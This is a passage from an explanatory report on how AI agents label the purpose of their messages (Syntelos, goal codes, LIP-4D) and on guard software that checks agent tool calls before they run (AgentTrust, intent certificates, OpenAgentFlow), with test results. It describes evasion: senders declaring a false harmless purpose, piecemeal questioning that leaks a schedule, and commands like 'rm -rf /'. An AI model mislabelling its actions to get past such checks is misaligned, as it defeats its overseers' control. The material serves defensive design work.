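These roots have 47 narrower categories between them. Hardman defines each category by its *telos*, Aristotle's word for an end. The telos is the possible outcome that all rational parties should agree is the reason for that kind of interaction. It should be as close to their ultimate aims as they can all agree on. Ana and Ben can agree that their agents are talking to find a time for the budget review. Ana's reason for wanting a later time, such as her train, is not part of the telos because Ben doesn't share it.

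A buyer and a seller use the same path and state their roles separately. This is part of Hardman's example of an offer to sell a camera:

```
{
  "goal": "/trade/swap",
  "role": "seller",
  "resource": {
    "type": "unspsc:45121600",
    "description": "Nikon D6",
    "parameters": {"min_price": 300}
  }
}
```

The number after `unspsc` is a standard product code. A buyer's agent looks for offers with the same goal and a matching role, so no software has to translate "selling" into "buying". Keeping the product out of the path also keeps the tree small. Hardman doesn't want separate categories for buying blue shoes and buying red ones.

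Syntelos is a conceptual proposal. Hardman calls the tree provisional and leaves a standards organisation to finish it. He illustrates it with scenarios, including a call about a debt and a search for a guitar teacher, but does not report testing whether different people or agents would choose the same path for the same message.

Two agents might well not choose the same label for the same message. Hardman intends the roots to be mutually exclusive, but a message about a frozen laptop could belong under `/serve/repair` (his example is a technician repairing a laptop), `/operate/fix` (resetting a frozen system) or `/share/assist` (troubleshooting a login error). The camera offer is also hard to classify. `/trade/swap` is for fixed terms and `/trade/deal` is for haggling, and a seller who names a minimum price seems open to haggling. If the offer were labelled `/trade/swap`, a buyer's agent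 that looked only for `/trade/deal` would miss it.

### A policy for Ben's agent

Suppose Ben lets his agent handle meetings by itself but wants to approve anything that involves buying or selling. He could write three rules:

```
/align/meet        allow
/trade             ask Ben first
everything else    refuse
```

When a proposal arrives, the agent looks for a rule for its exact path. If there is none, it removes the last part of the path and looks again.

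| Proposal | Path | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the budget review | `/align/meet` | `/align/meet` | Allowed |
| Sell Ben lunch for twelve | `/trade/swap` | `/trade` | Ben decides |
| Sell Ben a gym membership | `/trade/subscribe` | `/trade` | Ben decides |
| Reserve Room 4 | `/align/book` | Everything else | Refused |

Ben's rule for `/trade` covers lunch and gyms, though he never wrote a rule about either. It would also cover any category that somebody added under `/trade` later. The last row may surprise him, since a meeting usually needs a room. He allowed only one category under `/align`, so he would have to add `/align/book` or allow the whole branch.

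All the messages in a sale can have the same path whatever their performatives, so Ben needs only this one rule for commerce. In a tree of message types, he would have to repeat the rule under every performative a seller might use.

Ben could add exceptions, such as allowing `/trade/subscribe` to renew his newspaper. Hardman wants users to put broad rules at the top and exceptions further down. But the procedure he describes starts at the root and rejects a proposal as soon as a rule there forbids it. If Ben refused all trade except the newspaper, this procedure would never reach the exception. Starting with the most specific rule, as in the table, avoids this problem.

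Wildcards also have to be chosen carefully. In Hardman's notation, `*` matches one level of the tree and `**` matches any number, so a rule for `/trade/*` would miss a new category such as `/trade/bid/charity`, which is one level further down.

Under these rules, Ben's agent may start a conversation about a meeting, but it can still turn down 11:00. Hardman separates consent to a kind of interaction from consent to its terms. Someone who agrees to an identity check, for example, has not yet agreed to hand over a passport number.

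The purpose can also change partway through an exchange. A travel website first helps a customer choose dates and places, then asks for payment. Hardman treats these as two successive interactions, so an agent should check its rules again before the second. His *Intent and Boundaries* uses the term "intent boundary" for the point at which an outsider no longer knows enough about someone's intent to justify going further. In his example, Arthur clicks "Watch" on a streaming service to see a drama, and the service takes the click as agreement to a more expensive subscription. If the service had to declare the purpose `/trade/subscribe` then, Arthur's agent could stop and ask him. But the service profits from the confusion, so it has little reason to declare the change unless it has to.

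### The missile and the calendar again

Syntelos separates the two requests that FIPA labels the same way. Moving the budget review belongs under `/align/meet`. Launching a missile has no category of its own, and the nearest is `/operate/actuate`, which means changing the state of a device or system. The paths differ from the first word, and Ben's policy would allow the request to move the review and refuse the request to launch the missile.

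The result is worse for an agent that runs a building. It needs permission for `/operate/actuate` to turn on the lights, but a rule that allows the whole category would also allow the missile. Two interactions can have the same purpose and very different risks, as the following examples show. All except the missile are Hardman's.

| Path | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| `/care/treat` | Checking vital signs | Performing surgery |
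| `/govern/permit` | Authorising a data request | Granting administrator privileges |
| `/operate/actuate` | Turning on smart lights | Launching a missile |

Someone could add a weapons category to the tree, but if Hardman's reasoning about shoes applies here too, the missile should be a parameter, because the light and the missile are both devices that change state on command. A filter would then have to check the resource as well as the path. One of his scenarios already uses parameters this way. A member of an online organisation has an agent that abstains automatically in budget votes, but only if the amount is below $1,000. Checking the amount limits the risk, since `/govern/vote` covers both large and small budgets.

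`/operate/assign` means delegating a task to a subordinate agent. One of Hardman's examples is telling an AI to book a flight. The task could be anything, so this category is nearly as uninformative as `request`. Suppose Ben lets colleagues assign work to his agent, and one of them tells it to buy fifty laptops. If the message has the path `/operate/assign`, the rule for `/trade` won't apply to it. Ben could fix this by requiring every assignment to include the path of the task itself, here `/trade/swap`. Hardman allows one interaction to be nested inside another, but his definition of `/operate/assign` doesn't require an inner path.

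### When the sender chooses the path

Hardman's debt-collection case shows how much can depend on what the sender declares. Alice is willing to take calls about a loan she already has, but not calls from people who want to sell her a new one. Both kinds of call have the path `/trade/lend`, so her agent distinguishes them by role:

1. Her bank calls about loan 12345 and declares itself a creditor. The phone rings, and Alice sees that the bank wants to discuss repayment.
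2. A scammer who sells loan consolidation calls and declares himself a lender. Her agent blocks the call silently.

(Hardman prints more than one version of Alice's rules. In one of them, the same role is grounds for both allowing a call and blocking it, which must be a slip.)

The rule blocks the scammer because he states his role truthfully. If he claimed to be a creditor, it would let him through. Alice's agent could catch him by verifying who is calling and looking up the loan number to check whether Alice owes that caller money.

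A false declaration is harder to detect when it contains nothing to look up. Hardman criticises phone permissions because an app may ask for a user's contacts either to find friends or to send spam, and the permission is the same for both. Under Syntelos, an app that planned to send spam could declare `/relate/seek`, the category for finding new connections. A thief who asked Ben's agent to change Ana's password could declare whatever path Ana's own agent would use. In the experiment by Chugh and colleagues, an adversary pieced together a professor's week from separate questions. Every question would have fitted `/align/meet`, since Hardman's examples for that category include checking availability for a call.

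One of Hardman's suggestions does not rely on the sender. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents built on language models to tools such as databases and payment services. Hardman proposes tagging each tool with a purpose. A payment tool, for example, would be tagged `/trade/swap`, and an agent could use it only with a person's approval. If Ben's company assigns the tags itself, an outside sender can't change them by describing its request differently. This works best for tools that do one thing, because a general tool for running commands on a computer could serve almost any purpose in the tree.

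### Other vocabularies for purposes and actions

Syntelos grew out of an earlier scheme for software that handles digital credentials. In *Goal Codes*, Hardman (2020) introduced codes such as `aries.sell.consumer.fitness` and compared them to the subject line of an email. Each code applies to a whole conversation. A receiver can reject everything that matches `aries.sell.*`. Any community may invent codes under its own prefix without registering them.

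Goal codes show direction in the verb, so selling and buying need separate branches. Hardman thought at the time that a general verb such as "engage in commerce" would often be too vague to help the other party decide. Syntelos now has such a category, `/trade`, and relies on the role to show the direction. In the earlier document, Hardman also wrote that goals are "inherently self-attested" and that a receiver should not rely heavily on them. He expected misunderstandings to be a minor annoyance, because two agents would soon discover that their aims didn't match. Self-attested goals are reasonable for filtering out unwanted sales calls, but they would be a poor basis for letting an agent launch something.

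The page *Action* on Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines, lists 16 main types of action, including `OrganizeAction`, `TradeAction` and `ControlAction`. An action can have an agent, an object, other participants, an instrument and a result, so a program can record that John listened to music with Steve on an iPod. The vocabulary has no property for how much harm the action could do or whether anyone authorised it. The missile launch would probably be a `ControlAction`, as is turning on a flashlight.

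The Data Privacy Vocabulary is closer to Syntelos because it classifies reasons. A community group at W3C, the web standards organisation, maintains it for describing why an organisation processes personal data, though the vocabulary is not a W3C standard. W3C's *Purposes* (2026) arranges these reasons in a hierarchy where advertising is a kind of marketing and age verification is a kind of security measure. The group warns that there is no universal definition of a purpose. It notes that "service provision" means different things for a website, a delivery company and a medical centre, and recommends adding a description in ordinary language. It also concedes that one category, communication management, doesn't make clear what a communication is about, which is much the same defect that FIPA's `request` has.

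The meaning of a branch can also change after someone has written a rule for it. According to W3C's *Changelog for DPV 2.3* (2026), that version narrowed `ServiceProvision` and moved some of its purposes to a new, broader category, `ServiceManagement`. A company that had blocked everything under `ServiceProvision` would block less after updating, even if its rule stayed the same. The same could happen to Ben if a standards organisation reorganised `/trade`.

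### Tying a purpose to a sender and to evidence

A receiver could give more weight to a declared purpose if it knew who had declared it and had some evidence for it. *LIP-4D* (Ovidi, 2026) describes a way for an agent to supply both before it acts. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and it expires on 31 January 2027.

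In LIP-4D, the agent first describes what it wants to do and why. For the budget review, the main part of the message might look like this (the names are made up):

```
"intent": {
  "action": "org.example.calendar.move",
  "resource": "urn:example:ben:budget-review",
  "purpose": "/align/meet",
  "parameters": {"from": "10:00", "to": "11:00"},
  "constraints": {"max_uses": 1}
}
```

The purpose can be a sentence or a code, so a Syntelos path would fit. The exchange then goes as follows:

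1. Ana's agent signs the message and sends it to a "guardian", the software that enforces the policy.
2. The guardian checks the signature, the sender's identity and the time limits, then applies its own rules.
3. If it needs more evidence, it sends a challenge. It might ask for a test result or a person's approval, but not for the private reasoning of the agent's language model.
4. Ana's agent replies with the evidence.
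5. The guardian refuses, or issues a short-lived permission for this exact request.
6. Ana's agent presents the permission to the calendar, and the calendar or the guardian checks that the request is still the same.

For the last step, the software computes a digest of the request, which changes if anyone alters the purpose or the action. If Ana's agent decides on 11:30 instead, it needs a new permission. A person's approval must also apply to the specific action and have an expiry time, so Ben's general remark last week that Ana could move things around would not be enough.

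Ovidi writes, "A natural-language purpose is an assertion, not authority," and argues that the guardian must judge the action and the resource independently of the stated purpose. An attacker can state a harmless purpose for a harmful action. If a message described a missile launch as a calendar update, the guardian would still have to evaluate it as a missile launch.

Including the purpose is still useful because a guardian could reject a request whose action doesn't match it, such as a bank transfer with the purpose `/align/meet`. A signed purpose also gives investigators a statement they can later hold the sender to. Evidence can support some of the related claims. In Ovidi's example, an agent asks to read a user's name and picture and includes a token as evidence of the user's session. The token can support the claim that the user has logged in, but it can't show that the agent will only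 display the profile and not copy it elsewhere. The agent also describes the requested fields as "low-risk", which the guardian should verify against its own list.

LIP-4D is one of at least three competing individual proposals for attaching intent to what agents do. A second is the `intent` field in Cowles's draft. A third, *Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP)* (Haberkamp, 2026), is another Internet-Draft from July 2026. It proposes a signed token that accompanies every action in a chain of agents and links the action to the person who started the chain. Agents that adopted different proposals would need a translation between them.

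### Separating risk from purpose

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, go further and treat purpose as only one of several things to settle before an agent acts. Their example is an employee's request to rebook a trip because a vendor has moved a meeting. They would have software turn this into a structured object with four parts, which they call contracts:

| Contract | Question | In the travel example |
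|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What exactly is the task? | The employee must arrive before the meeting, in the same cabin class unless someone approves a change. |
| Evidentiary | What information may the agent use? | The current travel policy and booking, and flight data less than 15 minutes old |
| Procedural | How may it do the task? | Check the policy, compare flights, then hold a fare if the rules allow it |
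| Institutional | What may it do without asking? | Rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200 |

Domestic and international rebookings have the same purpose, and both would probably fall under `/align/travel`. Under the fourth contract, however, a person must approve the international trip. The contract also distinguishes between steps within one task. The agent may hold a fare and draft a message to the employee, but it may not buy an international ticket by itself.

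Armesto and Kolb deliberately keep risk out of the four contracts. They use it to decide how sure an agent must be that all four conditions hold. In slightly simplified form, their rule for an action a is:

```
The agent may do a without asking  if and only if
Pr(all four conditions hold for a) ≥ α(R(a))
```

R(a) is the severity of action a, and α(R(a)) is the confidence required to take it, which never falls as severity rises. Suppose an organisation requires 80% confidence for moving a meeting and 99.99% for launching a missile. An agent that is 95% sure of its instructions, information, method and authority may move the meeting but must not launch the missile. The threshold distinguishes the two requests by the harm they could do, which neither FIPA's labels nor the Syntelos tree can do alone.

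Someone still has to assign a severity to every action, and Armesto and Kolb provide no scale for doing so. The agent's 95% may also be wrong, particularly if a language model estimated it. Armesto and Kolb do point out that judging actions one at a time isn't enough. A company may let an employee draft payments and approve them, but not draft and approve the same payment. Their framework therefore includes rules for whole sequences of actions, which can account for cumulative risk. Such a rule might have protected the professor in Chugh and colleagues' experiment, provided the professor's agent could tell that the separate questions belonged together.

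Armesto and Kolb present this as a research agenda with no new experiments, and both are executives at a company that builds related software. They suggest testing it by changing one contract at a time, for example by replacing a current travel policy with an outdated one, and seeing whether an agent notices. Ovidi's draft also has no measurements, unlike some authorisation systems researchers have built for agents running on language models. Armesto and Kolb also warn that "authorised" means only that an action follows the organisation's policy, so an agent can satisfy all four contracts and still do harm if the policy allows it.

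## How agents built on language models tell risky requests from routine ones

Agents built on language models usually communicate through protocols newer than FIPA's. Two of the best known are MCP, Anthropic's 2024 standard for connecting agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 to let agents pass work to each other. Each has something that serves a similar purpose to FIPA's performatives, though neither has performatives in FIPA's sense.

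### What MCP and A2A kept from FIPA

Suppose Ben's calendar offers its functions as MCP tools. To move the budget review, his agent could send the calendar this message (the tool and its arguments are made up):

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 417,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "move_meeting",
    "arguments": {
      "meeting": "budget-review",
      "from": "10:00",
      "to": "11:00"
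    }
  }
}
```

MCP messages use the layout of JSON-RPC, a general format for asking another program to run a function. The `method` field is the closest thing to a performative. An agent sends `tools/call` to have the server run a tool, and the method is the same whether the tool is `move_meeting` or `launch_missile`. MCP has a separate method, `tools/list`, for finding out which tools a server offers, so a filter can at least distinguish that query from a request for action.

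The tool's name and arguments are the content. Instead of an ontology, the server publishes a list of its tools, each with a description and a schema that fixes the format of the arguments. This removes one of FIPA's difficulties, because an agent's language model can read the descriptions when the agent connects and doesn't need to know the vocabulary beforehand. But as Yuan, Lyu and colleagues point out in *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a schema guarantees only the form of a call. An agent could fill in every field of a `book_flight` tool correctly and still differ from the server on what booking a flight involves.

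A2A is meant for whole jobs. Ana's agent might write to Ben's agent, "Please move the budget review to 11:00", and Ben's agent could then open a task with its own identifier and state. The state can show that Ben's agent is working on the task, needs more information, has finished, has failed or has rejected it.

| FIPA | MCP tool call | A2A task |
|---|---|---|
| Performative of the request | `tools/call` | The operation for sending a message |
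| Content | The tool's name and arguments | Text, files or structured data |
| Ontology | The server's descriptions and schemas | The skills that the receiving agent lists in its public description |
| `refuse`, `failure` or `inform` in reply | A result or an error | The state of the task |

FIPA's labels for answers have survived better than its labels for requests. A2A separates a rejected task from a failed one, much as FIPA separated `refuse` from `failure`. But agents use the same A2A operation to request a task whether it is routine, like updating a calendar, or dangerous, like launching a missile.

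The name of an MCP tool is a better guide to risk than the message's method, since a filter could hold every call to `launch_missile` and let calls to `move_meeting` through. The name helps little when the tool is general, such as one that runs shell commands.

MCP also lets a server attach hints to a tool. In the 2025 versions of the specification, `readOnlyHint` means that the tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` means that it may delete or overwrite something. A tool without hints counts as possibly destructive. The hints are not guarantees, and under the specification clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. They also apply to the tool as a whole, not to each call, so the shell tool would have the same hints whatever command the agent gave it.

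An agent's credentials also don't show whether a request is risky. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, note that the June 2025 version of MCP gives guidance on who may connect to a server, but not on whether a user's current request justifies a particular tool's action.

### Protocols that leave meaning to developers

To find out how far newer protocols deal with meaning, Yuan and colleagues compared 18 of them on nine criteria. They relied mainly on the official specifications. Their ratings for MCP and A2A were:

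| Layer | Criterion | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Transport | Full | Full |
| | Streaming | Full | Full |
| | Security | Partial | Full |
| Syntax | Message schemas | Full | Full |
| | Stages of a task or session | Partial | Full |
| | Error handling | Full | Full |
| Meaning | Clarifying ambiguous requests | Little or none | Full |
| | Keeping a shared context | Little or none | Full |
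| | Verifying interpretations and results | Little or none | Partial |

Most of the 18 protocols did well on the first two layers and poorly on the third. Yuan and colleagues name A2A, Agora and PXP as the main exceptions. Most of the protocols would deliver the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield" but provide no standard way to ask which Springfield. Fleming and colleagues want to fill this gap with their negotiation layer.

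Developers then have to handle such questions in their prompts or in extra software around the agent. Two companies may do this differently, so their agents can exchange valid messages and still fail to work together.

The ratings are a matter of judgement, and Yuan and colleagues say that readers should not treat them as a ranking. One entry, CrowdES, has the lowest rating on all nine criteria, so it is unclear why it counts as a communication protocol. None of the criteria measures how much harm an action could do. The closest is verification, which includes checking whether the rules permit a step. One of the 18 entries, ANP, goes a little further by letting an agent publish a list of its actions and its policies on human authorisation.

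Two months later, *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classified protocols instead of grading them. It covers nine open-source protocols that were still maintained and demonstrably in use. Its five dimensions are the other party (an agent or a source of tools and data), the payload, whether the protocol keeps track of the interaction, how agents find each other, and how flexible the message schemas are.

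Two of the nine let agents negotiate a schema while they are running, and most of the others offer a choice of fixed ones. All the protocols for communication between agents could keep track of a session. Sander and colleagues expect protocols for tools and protocols for other agents to converge in the short term. In the long term they expect several layers of protocols to coexist, because no single design is likely to be the most versatile, the cheapest to run and the easiest to adopt. (µACP, with its four verbs, and CBCL, with its teachable dialects, make very different choices here.)

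The two surveys list privacy and policy enforcement among the remaining gaps. Neither survey has a criterion for the communicative act, which was central to FIPA's design.

### Dialogue acts without labels

Agents inform, ask, promise and refuse even when the protocol does not require them to label what they are doing. Eichhorn and colleagues showed this in an experiment with 13 models. They put five copies of one model in each group and asked every agent to predict the outputs of the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could try only eight inputs per function. The agents shared a message board but had no instruction to use it.

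Over 130 runs, the agents posted 1,243 messages. The model GPT-6 Astra divided these into 3,326 units, each with one communicative purpose, and labelled them with ten categories from DAMSL, the dialogue annotation scheme. Most of the categories have a rough counterpart in FIPA's library:

| Category | Example from the message board | Nearest FIPA act |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "I have no queries left." | `inform` |
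| Repeated assertion | "I ALREADY completed first negative axis." | None |
| Request for information | "Please post data files JSON entire so we can pool observations." | `query-ref` |
| Request for action | "Wait before querying!" | `request` |
| Possible option | "Can pool all observations." | None |
| Offer | "Happy to share full code if useful" | `propose` |
| Commitment | "I will share observed patterns/models." | `agree`, if another agent had asked |
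| Answer | "YES identical tasks/origins!" | `inform` |
| Acceptance | "I am holding all 8 of my queries per task" | `agree` |
| Rejection | "Do NOT run p4 or p5" | `reject-proposal` |

The messages would not have fitted FIPA's format easily. They contained 2.7 units on average, while a FIPA message has one performative. A unit could also belong to several categories. For example, "Do NOT run p4 or p5" both rejects another agent's proposal to test two points and requests an action.

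The mix of acts varied between models. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, over 90% of the units were assertions, and neither model asked for information. In most runs the Fable agents solved the problem alone and then posted a summary. Directions made up 18% of Gemini 4 Argon's units, compared with 9% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Argon also gained the most from the board. Its average score rose from 0.629 to 0.943 out of 1, while Sol and Astra each gained about 0.1.

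The labels may be less reliable than the scores. GPT-6 Astra labelled messages from 13 models, including its own, although the transcripts did not name the models. Eichhorn and colleagues did not have a person label the messages independently.

Even perfect labels would not separate "Wait before querying!" from an instruction to delete files, since both are requests for action.

### Rating the action by its effects

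Some developers have therefore built software that inspects an action just before an agent carries it out. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a check that sits between an agent and its tools. For each tool call, the software records the type of action, the name of the tool, the arguments and the exact command. It uses ten named action types, such as reading a file, deleting a file, running a shell command and calling another program's functions, plus one for unknown actions.

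The software compares the record with 170 rules. It assigns one of five risk levels (none, low, medium, high or critical) and returns one of four verdicts:

- *Allow* lets the action go ahead.
- *Warn* also lets it go ahead, but with a warning.
- *Block* stops it.
- *Review* refers it to a person or to another policy.

To decide what the right answers were for the test cases, Yang followed a short list of questions. They can also serve to compare the calendar update with a destructive shell command, `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on a computer:

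| Question | Moving the budget review | `rm -rf /` |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user undo it without help, such as a backup? | Yes, by moving it back | No, so the risk is at least high |
| How far does it reach beyond the agent's own project? | To a calendar on another computer, which raises the risk to low | To the whole system, which raises the risk to critical |
| Does it involve passwords or other credentials? | No | The risk is already critical |
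| Verdict | Allow | Block |

The calendar's risk score is debatable. Yang raises the risk by one level for each step outwards from the project's files, first to the user's files, then to the system's, and finally to other computers. The table counts the calendar as one step. If it counted as three, like other computers, the risk would be high. That would conflict with how easy the move is to undo, and Yang's instructions call for a review in such cases.

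The software has a rule against forced deletion of whole folders, which blocks `rm -rf /`. Yang marks `rm -rf ./node_modules` as safe. It uses the same tool and the same verb, but deletes only a folder of downloaded code that a programmer can easily fetch again. The two commands differ only in their argument, so a label for the tool or the type of action could not distinguish them.

AgentTrust would probably allow the calendar update because its default verdict is "allow" when no rule or risk pattern matches an action. The rules mostly concern files, shell commands, cloud accounts, databases and credentials, so a call to `launch_missile` might not match any of them either. To avoid allowing that call by default, a company would need to write a rule for it or change the default to "review". AgentTrust can also use a language model as a second check, which might detect a danger that no rule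 covers.

Yang tested the software on 300 actions. With rules alone, it gave the right verdict in 95.0% of cases and the right risk level in 73.7%. Many of the wrong risk levels confused high with critical, which lead to the same verdict. The software failed to give a clear "allow" to 3 of the 133 safe actions and let through 7 of the 129 it should have blocked. The median check took 1.7 milliseconds.

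Yang then had the language model DeepSeek-V3 check every action the rules had not already blocked, and used the stricter of the two verdicts. Only one dangerous action got through, but false alarms among the safe actions rose from 3 to 12, and the median time rose to about 1.5 seconds. Overall accuracy fell to 88.0%, with 21 more mistakes.

Yang attributes this fall to the greater number of safe actions in the test, but those account for only nine of the 21 extra mistakes. The second opinion could not make a correct "block" verdict wrong, so at least 12 must have come from the 38 actions that deserved a warning. The language model was apparently too strict with those actions as well as with safe ones.

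A second test, of 630 actions, gave similar results for the rules alone, with 2.1% false alarms and 6.4% of the dangerous actions getting through. Yang gives the overall accuracy as 96.7% in one place and 95.4% in another. Yang had added rules after seeing which of these actions the software got wrong, so this was not a fresh test. Yang also decided the right answers for the 300-case test, and other people might disagree with some of them.

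### Checking the action against the user's request

An action can be low-risk in general and still be something the user never asked for. If Ana asks her agent to summarise some records, it has no reason to export them all, even if her account allows exports. Zhu and Wang's system derives a temporary permission, which they call an intent certificate, from the user's latest request. Unlike Hardman's purposes, which come from whoever sends the message, a certificate comes from the agent's own user. Instructions in an attachment or a web page cannot add to it.

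A certificate contains the class of action, the items it may affect, limits on the effect and an expiry time. The classes include `read`, `summarize`, `create`, `update`, `delete` and `export`, with `unknown` for unclear requests. For "Move the budget review to 11:00", it would allow an `update` to that one meeting. The system then works as follows:

1. It starts with the tools that the agent's account permits.
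2. It hides any tool that the certificate doesn't cover, such as the one for deleting meetings.
3. When the agent proposes a call, it checks the arguments and the expected effect against the certificate.
4. It refuses the call, asks the user to clarify, saves a draft, requires a preview or a confirmation, or carries out the action.

The certificate can only take permissions away:

```
tools visible for this request ⊆ tools the agent's account permits
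```

Zhu and Wang give the example of a user who asks the agent to delete record `rec-123` because it is a duplicate. The agent may propose deleting that record, subject to a preview, but not `rec-124`. Some requests need more than one certificate. If the user says "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the first certificate allows only searching and displaying. The system issues another certificate for the deletion after the user chooses a record.

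This method would distinguish a missile launch from a calendar request as long as nobody had asked for a launch, because the launch tool would be hidden. If an authorised user did ask for one, the action would presumably fall into a high-risk class, and the system would require a review.

Zhu and Wang first tested the checking on 176 synthetic tasks, using certificates they had written by hand. It added less than a tenth of a millisecond to the median time. With certificates, none of the 74 hostile or ambiguous tasks exposed an unjustified high-risk tool or led to a draft that went beyond the request, whereas all 74 did one or the other without them. The system completed 44 of the 102 harmless tasks without review, the same number as without certificates.

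The results were much worse when language models wrote the certificates and planned the calls. Three models each attempted 34 tasks three times, for a total of 306 trials:

| Trials | Outcome | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 198 hostile or ambiguous | Carried out an unsafe action | 0 |
| | Saved an unsafe draft | 40 |
| 108 harmless | Completed without review | 0 |
| | Saved a draft for approval | 36 |
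| | Failed because the model wrote an invalid call | 67 |
| | Asked for clarification or named an unknown action | 5 |

The zero in the first row is less reassuring because the third row is also zero. In these trials the system completed nothing, safe or unsafe, without review. It was also slow, with the slowest 5% of trials taking more than 10 to 50 seconds, depending on the model.

Most failures on harmless tasks were the models' own mistakes rather than false alarms. All three models were open-weight and well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably write fewer invalid calls.

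In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the agent proposed a larger amount than the user had asked for, and the certificate did not set a strict enough limit. In a separate test, the models correctly identified the class of a request, such as an update, 73 to 85% of the time, but correctly identified the exact items the agent was allowed to act on only 18 to 58% of the time.

Zhu and Wang re-scored the same trials under stricter rules for what a certificate must contain. The stricter rules would have eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but also reduced the number of useful drafts from 36 to 15.

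### Checking the action against what happened before

Sometimes neither the request nor the action looks suspicious unless you know what the agents did earlier. Suppose an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses it in a report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. Each step may be normal for the agent that performs it, but together the steps send employees' pay details outside the company. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a check needs to follow the whole session across all the agents involved.

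Their software intercepts every action that passes through it after an agent has decided on it and before it takes effect. It converts clicks, tool calls and other actions into one format, then checks them in up to four stages:

1. It applies explicit rules, for example that a scheduling agent may not use tools outside its role.
2. It compares the content of the action with sensitive values that appeared earlier in the session.
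3. If the rules don't settle the matter, a further check considers what the action means.
4. Unresolved actions, and those for which a rule requires review, go to a final assessment by a language model.

The software can allow an action, deny it, rewrite it or send it for further review. It keeps its own record of where sensitive values came from, so it doesn't have to rely on the agents' explanations.

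In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent looks up a phone number in the user's contacts, then creates a calendar event with the number in its notes. A rule can forbid this because other people or agents may read the calendar, or may later copy its contents into an email. The same call without the phone number would be allowed. Both calls use the same tool for the same type of action, and a risk rating for "create a calendar event" would be low.

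Whether this is harmful depends on the user. Many people put a phone number in a calendar entry so they can call when they are running late. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a working system might need confirmations or exceptions for things the user has authorised, but the software can't recognise an authorisation that nobody has recorded.

The first test had 300 cases, and the software was right in 94.0% of them. It stopped 164 of the 172 forbidden actions and wrongly stopped 10 of the 128 permitted ones. But 158 of the forbidden actions were transfers of private data from one app or tool to another, so the test mainly measured how well the software enforced the ban on such transfers.

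A rival system called AgentSpec did almost as well, with 93.0%, when it received a structured record of the same session. But the accuracy of the safety classifier Llama Guard fell from 87.3% to 73.3% when Chen and colleagues put the earlier events in front of the current action as plain text, so a checker needs the history in a form it can use.

The better evidence comes from a set of 1,220 cases by other researchers. Each contains a user's request, the history so far and a tool call that the agent is about to make. Chen and colleagues compared their software with the language model Qwen3.8-27B, which they also used for the final stage:

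| | Safe calls stopped (of 868) | Unsafe calls missed (of 352) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAgentFlow | 17 | 12 | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B on every call | 99 | 5 | 91.5% |

The model alone missed fewer unsafe calls but interfered with almost six times as many safe ones. OpenAgentFlow sent only 502 of the 1,220 calls to the model for final assessment, which also saves computing time. In the 300-case test, the first two stages almost always finished in under half a millisecond. On an emulated Android phone, where the agents also had to operate real apps, the software blocked only 82.5% of the attacks.

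AgentTrust can also look for dangerous sequences, such as reading a file of secrets and then sending data to an outside address. But Yang's tests presented every action separately, and switching this feature off did not change the accuracy. Yang acknowledges that the feature still needs to be tested on sequences of actions.

History also isn't enough if the software has no information about who may do what, as with the false cancellation in Chugh and colleagues' experiment. OpenAgentFlow's rules can limit what each agent may do, but someone has to write those limits first.

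### What the checks cost

The three systems measure different things, so their results are only roughly comparable:

| System | Test | False alarms | Dangerous actions missed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust, rules only | 300 separate actions | 2.3% | 5.4% | Median 1.7 milliseconds |
| AgentTrust with a language model | The same 300 | 9.0% | 0.8% | Median 1.5 seconds |
| Zhu and Wang's certificates | 306 trials with language models | No harmless task finished without review | 20% saved as drafts, none carried out | 5% of trials took over 10 to 50 seconds |
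| OpenAgentFlow | 1,220 calls with their history | 2.0% | 3.4% | Rules under half a millisecond in a separate test; 41% of calls also went to a final model assessment |

Yang counts a warning about a safe action as a false alarm, even though the action still goes ahead. In Zhu and Wang's system, however, a draft changes nothing until someone approves it.

In the invented log of 100 messages, five of them dangerous, a check with OpenAgentFlow's error rates on the 1,220 cases would lead Ben's company to hold about seven messages (two of them harmless) instead of all 60 requests. It would miss a dangerous message about once in every six such logs. The check would remove about 74% of the uncertainty about whether a message was dangerous, compared with 13% for the label `request`.

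The real figures could be quite different, because the company's messages would not resemble the test cases. If only one message in a thousand were dangerous, the same error rates would produce about 20 false alarms for every dangerous message caught. Someone would have to read every flagged message, and a person who approves harmless requests all day may well approve a dangerous one too.
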